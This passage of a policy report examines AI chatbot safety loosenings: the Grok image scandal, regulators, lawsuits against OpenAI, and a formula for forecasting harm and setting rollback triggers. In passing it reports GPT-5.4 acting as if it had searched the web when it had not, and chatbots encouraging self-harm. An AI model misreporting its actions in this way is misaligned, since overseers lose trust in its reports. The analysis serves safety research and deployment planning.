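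These opinions may not carry over to chatbots. Survey respondents are judging a stranger's post, whereas a chatbot user who gets a refusal is judging a decision about their own request, so someone could want platforms to restrict other people and still resent a chatbot that restricts them. People who compared answers on Chatbot Arena judged refusals harshly.

Users' predictions that they will leave a platform are a poor guide to whether they do. In March 2023, five months after Musk bought Twitter, Pew found that a quarter of the site's American users thought they were unlikely to be using it in a year. If a quarter had left and nobody had replaced them, the share of US adults using the site would have dropped from 23 percent in 2021 to about 17 percent. Pew measured 22 percent later in 2023 and 21 percent in 2025. Pew counts anyone who ever uses the site, so these figures don't show whether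 people used it less, but Hickey and colleagues' sample of ordinary posts also grew after the purchase.

ChatGPT kept gaining users despite bad publicity. It had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when the Raine family sued OpenAI, and 900 million by early 2026. It might have grown faster without the lawsuits, but a developer that waits for users to leave before tightening its model's safety behaviors may never tighten them.

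### Advertisers

General Motors paused its advertising on Twitter on October 28, 2022, the day after Musk bought the company and before he had changed any rules. GM also had other reasons to be wary, since it competes with Musk's car company, Tesla. Other large companies followed, and by November 4 Musk was complaining of a "massive drop in revenue." In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue was down by about half. That September he said it was down 60 percent in the United States and blamed the Anti-Defamation League for pressuring advertisers.

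X's advertising revenue has been slow to recover. Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021. In March 2025, the research firm Emarketer forecast $2.26 billion for that year. That would be X's first annual growth under Musk, but only about half the 2021 level. Legal pressure may explain some of that growth. X sued a group of advertisers in August 2024 over an alleged boycott, and Emarketer's analyst suggested that some companies were now buying ads to avoid legal trouble.

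Looser speech rules explain only part of X's loss of advertising. Musk also laid off much of the sales staff, let impersonators buy verification badges, and in November 2023 endorsed an antisemitic post, after which IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising on the site. Meta loosened its rules without most of these other problems, and its advertising revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 16 percent higher than a year earlier. Many advertisers could do without X but have few substitutes for Facebook and Instagram.

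Advertisers have less leverage over a company that sells chatbot subscriptions. Its income comes mostly from users and businesses, and a harmful answer in a private chat doesn't appear beside a brand's ad where a journalist can photograph it. This protection is weakening because OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although it said it would keep them away from sensitive topics such as mental health. Grok was more exposed from the start, because X displayed Grok's pictures in the same feed as ads.

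### Governments and Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok, on the weekend of January 10 and 11, 2026. ICTbusiness' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok* notes both bans. The Philippines followed within days. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards. The table counts days from December 31, when Musk shared his bikini picture and requests rose sharply.

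| Authority | First formal step | Days after December 31 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocks, January 10 and 11 | 10 to 11 | Access restored |
| United Kingdom | Investigation of X, January 12 | 12 | Open in October, no finding or fine |
| California | Investigation, then a letter on January 16 | 16 or fewer | In talks with xAI in February |
| European Commission | Investigation of X, January 26 | 26 | Open in December |
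| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, November 23 | 327 | Undecided |

A government can impose a block quickly because it doesn't have to prove anything first. An investigation can lead to much heavier penalties, but none of those listed had produced a finding by the time the three countries lifted their blocks.

The British regulator Ofcom is investigating whether X broke the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and limit the risk of illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers withdraw or internet providers block the site. As of October 14, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

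Ofcom's clearest finding so far is that some accounts on X could reach age-restricted pornography without proving the user's age. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom notes that the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* reports that the investigation covers X but not xAI because of the scope of the Act. Grok's private app, which kept making sexualized images after the public account had mostly stopped, therefore appears to fall outside the case.

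The European Union has a similar law, the Digital Services Act. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that it did not. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that the reports have little value if X can choose which of its features to assess.

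Vergnolle considers the case a test of the whole law, because there is little doubt that such material is illegal. That is true of images that sexualize children, but they were a small part of what Grok posted. Far more of the images showed adults in bikinis, which raise a harder legal question, and this may be one reason regulators are slow. Vergnolle also writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images that sexualize children, but that figure is an estimate based on 101 images, not a minimum.

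Politics may also be a factor, as European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the law less, according to Vergnolle. The Commission has already fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, though that fine was not about Grok. The US government has said it will join Musk's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

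California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A month later, his office was still seeking confirmation that xAI had stopped (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

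### A new European law

European lawmakers banned nudification apps. Three new provisions in the EU's AI Act began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban took eleven months, which is quick for legislation, and it covers AI systems whether or not they belong to a social platform.

The EU ban may not cover much of what Grok did, however. It prohibits systems that generate depictions of an identifiable person's intimate body parts or sexually explicit acts without consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A picture that puts a stranger in a bikini is degrading, but it might not meet that description.

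Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI "nudification" has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Small anonymous sites are hard to reach, but a large company with offices in Europe has more to lose by ignoring the law, so the ban could deter a company like xAI from loosening an image editor even if it does little about the sites.

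### Courts

A Dutch court ordered X and xAI to stop Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images, after the organization Offlimits showed in March 2026 that the chatbot's safeguards still had gaps. The court didn't have to decide why xAI had allowed the images.

That question is central to Virginia's case. Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on November 23 (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to a lagging product. The AI company, now called SpaceXSI, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool and says it acted promptly. The Reuters tests complicate that defense, because reporters got sexualized pictures simply by asking for them.

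The states may find it easier to show that safeguards were missing than that someone removed them, because X's one-click editor was a new feature and could have launched without any. The difference hardly matters to the people in the pictures, but Jones's accusation depends on a deliberate choice. "Spicy Mode," which the company openly marketed, is better evidence of such a choice than the editor.

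Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

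Their main claim is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of making its models agreeable and humanlike so that users would depend on them. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and wanted rules for the whole industry.

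The states have to prove only that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI said, not that it became less safe, so these claims are mostly not about loosening. A developer that announces a loosening honestly might therefore face a weaker deception claim, though it could still be liable for the harm. The accusation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing is more closely related to loosening, but a poorly tested model can be dangerous even if nobody weakened its rules.

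The Raine family's amended complaint challenges a loosening much more directly, alleging that OpenAI deliberately weakened its self-harm rules. Several newer private cases concern the design and release of GPT-4o. In October, Tech Justice Law filed suits for the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide and for two adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The group expects the suits to become part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. It calls OpenAI's decision to release the product "deliberate and voluntary," which is different from alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard.

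The eight states want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, and civil penalties and damages. Some also want a much broader order that would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

The states have a precedent in mind: the litigation against Meta over children's safety, which 42 attorneys general took part in during 2023. Meta settled almost three years later, in August 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states' approach won $942 million from Meta. The two figures probably measure different things, because one is about nineteen times the other. Either amount is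 large enough to worry a company's board. But the settlement was about social media, and a settlement doesn't establish what the law requires of a chatbot.

Attorneys general from both parties have brought these cases, but they have mostly sued different companies. Seven of the eight suing OpenAI are Republicans, while the two suing Musk's companies are Democrats. Officials of both parties evidently want to be seen protecting children, but which company they sue first may depend on the company's politics.

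### What OpenAI changed

On October 30, 2026, sixteen days after the eight states sued, OpenAI announced new limits on information about weapons and violence. Teenagers will no longer get practical answers about weapons or security systems, even if the question looks harmless, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026).

ChatGPT will give users of any age less specific answers about past mass attacks and the attackers. It won't piece together how an attack happened, or explain what weapons were involved and where they came from, even if the details are elsewhere online. OpenAI says these limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking. People can still ask about warning signs or the effects on victims.

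ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about one for every 4.5 million of its 900 million weekly users. It promised a report on violence prevention in early 2027.

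The states had alleged that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings, so the limits address one of their complaints. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits led to the limits. OpenAI had already started alerting parents in July about accounts it closed over violence and launched its teen mode in August, after Florida sued but before the eight states did. Such rules also take time to design and test, so the lawsuits may have affected the announcement of the limits more than their development.

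Novelists, historians and security guards all have good reasons to ask how an attack happened, but OpenAI's limits apply whatever the reason. This is a step back toward judging requests by topic, the approach safe-completion was supposed to replace. The limits may also have little benefit if the information is easy to find elsewhere, although a chatbot can still save an attacker time by assembling scattered facts into one account.

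### Pressure to refuse less

Some users push developers to loosen restrictions instead. Complaints about refusals and moralizing led OpenAI to loosen ChatGPT in March 2026, seven months before it announced the new limits. These complaints reach a company faster than evidence of harm does, because users notice a refusal immediately.

American officials have also treated restrictions on AI models as censorship. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. That July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The order applies only to federal purchases, but it gives developers that want federal contracts a reason to comply.

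Regulators have also acted against advertisers. In June 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on the condition that the combined company would not steer clients away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. Advertisers can still decide on their own to leave a platform, but the condition makes it harder for an agency to organize a boycott like the one Musk complained about.

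These officials mostly object to how models handle politics, while the lawsuits are mainly about children, suicide, violence and sexual images. A developer can satisfy both by loosening political answers and tightening the rest, as OpenAI has roughly done since February 2025. The demands conflict when a topic is both political and dangerous. For example, under the October limits, ChatGPT will withhold some details from anyone who asks for an account of a politically motivated massacre.

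## Forecasting the effect of a planned loosening

Lawsuits and new laws come after the harm, so a developer deciding whether to loosen a safety behavior needs to estimate the effect beforehand. Few loosenings of chat models have been measured well enough to base an estimate on. Social platforms have a longer record, but only part of it applies to chat models.

### What carries over from social platforms

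When X and Facebook relaxed their rules, the increase in hate speech was limited by how much people were willing to write, and most people write none. This probably helps explain why it rose by roughly 40 to 70 percent relative to other activity, rather than many times over. A chat model writes the content itself, so it has to moderate its own output, as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out. If a model that used to fulfill 5 percent of some kind of request starts to fulfill 25 percent, harmful answers increase fivefold even if users don't change their behavior. The increases seen on platforms are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a chat model, and are probably too low for one that used to refuse almost all such requests.

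According to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), AI companies can probably moderate more effectively than platforms because they control how the content is produced as well as what gets blocked. But *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that they show each answer immediately, with no human moderator at that point. The only reader of a chatbot's answer has therefore usually read it before anyone could object, whereas a platform can take down a post before most of its audience has seen it.

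Findings about how users react are more useful, since they don't depend on who writes the content. If the promise of looser rules helped increase hate on X before Musk took over, announcing looser rules for a chatbot could also change what people ask it for.

Most chats also have no audience, whereas bans on influencers worked by reducing the attention they got. The exceptions are Grok's public replies and the images and videos that users share, to which the platform evidence on audiences applies almost directly. For private chats, Facebook's experience still suggests that an average can hide harm to a small group. Its site-wide figures for abuse barely changed while members of Congress received many more threats, and an average over all ChatGPT conversations could just as easily hide harm to users in crisis. That harm is also harder to recognize than a hateful post because, as OpenAI acknowledges,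 the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages.

People on a platform are mostly harmed by what they see, but a chatbot can also give bad advice, help an attacker do something he couldn't have done alone, or become the only one a lonely person talks to. Studies of hate speech can't show how large these harms are. The evidence on displacement is still relevant to attackers, since Parler's committed users quickly found substitutes and a determined attacker probably would too. For attachment, the withdrawals of Replika's roleplay and GPT-4o are much better evidence than anything from X or Facebook.

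### A formula for the extra harm

Because platform percentages don't carry over, a forecast has to be built from the model's own numbers. Let *N* be the number of conversations a day, *p* the share in which the user seeks a certain kind of content, and *c* the compliance rate for those requests. With 0 for before the loosening and 1 for after, the number of extra harmful outputs a day is:

*N*(*p*₁*c*₁ − *p*₀*c*₀)

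Some harmful outputs lead to no harm, and others lead to harm that would have happened anyway with another tool. The counterfactual share is the fraction of harmful outputs that lead to harm which would not have happened without the loosened model. Multiplying the number of harmful outputs per day by this share gives the extra harm events per day, and multiplying that by the detection lag in days gives the total before anyone reacts.

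The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share seeking the content | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Requests for the content a day | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Compliance rate | 5% | 25% |
| Harmful outputs a day | 500 | 5,000 |

The loosening adds 4,500 harmful outputs a day. If the counterfactual share is 10 percent, that means 450 extra harm events a day. The total would be 4,950 over 11 days, slightly longer than X took to restrict Grok's image editor, and 135,000 over 300 days, which is closer to the lags for ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots.

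The higher compliance rate alone would have added 2,000 outputs a day, and the doubling of requests alone would have added 500. The remaining 2,000 extra outputs occur because the higher compliance rate also applies to the new requests. A developer that estimates the two effects separately and adds them will miss almost half of the increase.

The formula leaves out severity, so a developer should apply it to each kind of content separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes severity in a similar calculation for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The formula also treats the daily rate as constant, although requests to Grok grew for days as people saw what it would do. If the loosening attracts new users, *N* also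 needs separate values for before and after the change.

### Where the numbers can come from

The developer already knows *N*, but estimates of *p* depend heavily on how the category is defined. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent of weekly users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, reports toxic content from users in 6.8 to 9.7 percent of conversations. This figure is higher because its software counts rude or disrespectful comments as toxic. Using it for a category as narrow as OpenAI's could inflate a forecast about fiftyfold.

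Compliance rates are easier to measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, a recent open-weight model, refuses or redirects 94.7 percent of clearly harmful requests and 83.4 percent of ambiguous ones that seek harmful content, so it complies with at most 5.3 and 16.6 percent. The Anti-Defamation League's *The Safety Divide* reports that 26 percent of GPT-5's answers contained harmful content and none of GPT-4o's did. The league calls this test exploratory. It used ten prompts and searched the answers for words like "weapon," which a responsible answer can also contain.

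A single update can change these rates greatly. In October 2025, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 mental health experts and cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers to prompts about psychosis that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 27 to 92 percent. A loosening could presumably move the rate as far in the other direction.

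Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, did a similar calculation for Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to estimates of all US chatbot users, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, then 20 percent, and 8 percent from October. That makes 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share that went badly fell by almost half, but the total rose by two-thirds because use tripled. Both totals are probably too high, since OpenAI's tests used conversations it considered challenging.

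A developer can also forecast the rate of harmful outputs directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with the current model, cuts each off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

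The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, and it did so in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall as the forecasts for that release, because many of the rates hardly moved. That assumption can't be used to forecast the effect of a loosening, because a loosening is meant to change the rates.

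The simulation has a bigger weakness here. Its prompts come from people who were using the old model, so it combines the new compliance rate with the old demand. In the invented example, it would predict 2,500 harmful outputs a day, half the true number. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled. Outsiders can run the same test on the public WildChat conversations, but the average error is larger, a factor of 2.4 compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's recent data.

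### Which inputs matter most

Doubling any one input in the example roughly doubles the result, so the inputs that vary most from case to case matter most. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were, with a lag of 300 days.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Total harm events before anyone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 10 million | 5 to 20 million | 67,500 to 270,000 |
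| Share seeking the content afterward | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1% | 60,000 to 735,000 |
| Compliance rate afterward | 25% | 8% to 75% | 33,000 to 435,000 |
| Counterfactual share | 10% | 1% to 50% | 13,500 to 675,000 |
| Detection lag | 300 days | 1 to 700 days | 450 to 315,000 |

Some of these ranges are based on real cases. A compliance rate of 8 percent would be a 60 percent increase, similar to the increases in harmful answers from one generation of GPT and Claude models to the next, while 75 percent is typical of models without safeguards. Demand could stay the same or grow tenfold, and the number of images Grok posted grew even faster. The lag was less than a day for Grok's antisemitic posts and 23 months for the record of Meta's meeting. The range for the counterfactual share is a guess.

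Detection lag matters most, with a 700-fold difference between the ends of its range. The counterfactual share comes next, at 50-fold, and matters most for the daily figure, which doesn't depend on the lag. New demand changes the total only 12-fold, but it produces the highest total in the table, and developers can't measure it before they announce the change. The compliance rate, the input developers usually test, changes the total about 13-fold.

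### What people can already get elsewhere

A common defense of loosening is that people can get the same thing from another model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the principle that a model adds little risk if it only provides what is already cheap and available elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations never compare the model with those alternatives.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Other users had made 8,164 repackaged copies, so deleting an original hardly affects availability. An earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that such models comply with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. One such model, from the startup Abliteration, appears to be aimed at developers annoyed by mainstream models' refusals, according to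 Wright.

Users also move between AI services when the rules change, as banned users move between platforms. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a report that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

Alternatives lower the counterfactual share most when the user is determined, knows where to look and needs only the information. They lower it much less when the user is acting on impulse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of the 4,500 extra outputs go to determined users. Forty percent of those outputs lead to harm, but 90 percent of the time the user would have done the same harm with another tool, so the counterfactual share is 4 percent. The rest go to casual users. Only 15 percent of these outputs lead to harm, but 80 percent of that harm would not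 have happened otherwise, so the counterfactual share is 12 percent. The determined users account for 45 extra harm events a day and the casual users for 405. The ranking could reverse after weighting for severity, because a determined attacker may do far more damage per event.

Grok is the best evidence that making a capability easier to use can matter more than whether it was already available. Apps that undress people in photos had existed since at least 2019. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that in January 2026 researchers found 55 in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads combined. Yet Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Beforehand, in December 2025, a forecaster could easily have expected another such tool to change little. Some of the people who requested the images might otherwise have used an app,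 but many were joining in with a joke they had just seen, and no app would have posted the result under the victim's own photo.

The market for models without safeguards also suggests that convenience increases use. 10a Labs found that people were publishing about 30 applications a month built on or recommending such models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as the models became easier to install. The supply of new models didn't jump until November, so that jump can't explain the earlier growth. The timing doesn't prove that convenience caused the growth, however, and an AI model classified the applications without a human check.

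The defense is especially weak for self-harm. According to Wright, even Abliteration says its models won't write text describing self-harm. More importantly, a person in crisis is usually talking to the chatbot they already use and trust, not comparing products.

Loosening a mainstream model so that it gives general information about a risky subject may also stop some users from looking for a model that gives full instructions. Total harm could then fall even though the mainstream model produces more harmful outputs. This is an argument for moderate loosening, but nobody has measured how often users switch in this way.

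### Learning from earlier cases

Reference-class forecasting can check an estimate like this. The forecaster collects similar past decisions, finds out how often they ended badly, and starts from that rate before considering what is special about the new plan. This guards against the common mistake of judging a plan only by its own details and forgetting that most earlier plans also looked sensible.

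The main flaw in forecasting from past cases is that the best-known loosenings are the ones that went badly. Suppose developers loosened a model's safety behaviors 20 times and caused serious harm four times. If the press covered all four harmful changes but only four of the 16 harmless ones, a forecaster working from news reports would find eight cases and put the rate of serious harm at 50 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. Forecasters can easily leave out cases like OpenAI's looser rules on political topics and images, which produced no recorded disaster.

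News reports also miss harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that incident databases built from them over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow or widespread ones. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one database had one American case of chatbot-related suicide or violence from 2024 and three from 2025. They estimated that there were millions of bad conversations in the same period. Most of those presumably did not end in physical harm, but the gap is so wide that a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that private chats are safe.

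The record also leaves out plans that companies abandoned. OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode before anyone could see its effects. If companies tend to drop their riskiest plans, the changes that reach users will look safer than a typical proposal.

A better list would start from announcements, release notes and old versions of published guidelines, and include every loosening whether or not anything happened. The forecaster should then group the cases by subject and by whether the output is public. A rate based on political answers would be a poor guide to what happens when developers change how a model talks to suicidal users. The groups will be small, so any rate calculated from them should carry a wide margin of error.

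### Precautions

A staged release limits *N* while the developer learns the true values of the other inputs. In the invented example, a trial with a random 1 percent of users covers 100,000 conversations a day. The old model would produce about five harmful outputs a day in this trial and the loosened one about 25, so the difference would be obvious within a day or two.

A quiet trial won't measure new demand, however, because its users won't know that the rules have changed and will mostly ask for what they asked for before. With the higher demand in the example, the same trial group would produce 50 harmful outputs a day. A developer could next announce the change in one country and compare requests there with those in a similar country. It should also avoid promoting the new permission the way Musk did with his bikini picture. Publishing the rule is enough for people who want to check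 it.

Small trials also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but with 10 million conversations a day it would happen about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing each prompt only once or a few times can also miss failures, because the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on a later try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. It estimates each test prompt's chance of producing the harmful behavior and uses the highest of these chances to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many requests.

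Limiting a behavior to verified users works only if it keeps out the people who would misuse it. Suppose a tenth of users pass the check, but they make 40 percent of the harmful requests because people who want the content have more reason to apply. The check then removes 60 percent of the harmful requests, not 90 percent. For a dangerous skill, even 90 percent may be too little. On the assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, open access to a model with strong hacking abilities would add about $68 billion a year in damage, and keeping the addition below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of that level. They call their inputs illustrative and ignore AI's help to defenders, so the exact figure means little. Their advice to audit identity checks, including the rates of wrongful approval and account takeover, applies to erotica as much as to hacking.

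Monitoring is the most valuable precaution in the example because it shortens the detection lag. Halving the new compliance rate would cut the 300-day total from 135,000 to 60,000. Keeping the looser model but discovering the harm after 11 days would cut it to 4,950. Complaints won't reveal harm in private chats that quickly, so the developer has to look for it across whole conversations and in the small groups most at risk, while protecting users' privacy as much as the task allows. It should also repeat its tests after any major change to the model's training, its tools or the way it is released, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends.

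Finding the harm helps only if someone acts on it. X left Grok's image editor open for six days after French officials complained. A developer can make such delays less likely by deciding before the release what would trigger a rollback and who can order one.

In the 1 percent trial, the developer might accept 25 harmful outputs a day but not 50. It could promise to restore the old behavior after any day with 40 or more. If the true average is 25, chance alone would trigger a rollback about once in 290 days. If demand has doubled, the count would reach 40 on more than nine days out of ten. For the worst content, such as a sexual image of a child, one confirmed case should trigger a rollback.

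Companies already make some commitments of this kind. Anterola and colleagues cite a count in which nine of 12 published company safety policies set conditions for halting a deployment. They also compare a company that had a threshold for cyber risk with one that didn't. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as high-risk under its cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts but triggered no protocol, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A company without a threshold can still add protections, but outsiders can't hold it to a commitment it never made.

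These policies mostly concern catastrophic misuse, so a decision to allow erotica or to refuse less often about self-harm might not trigger them. Companies can also withhold a release for less dramatic reasons. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar." Rolling back a loosening is harder than withholding a release because users already have it and some will protest. The developer should keep the old version running during the trial and tell users from the start that the change may not last.
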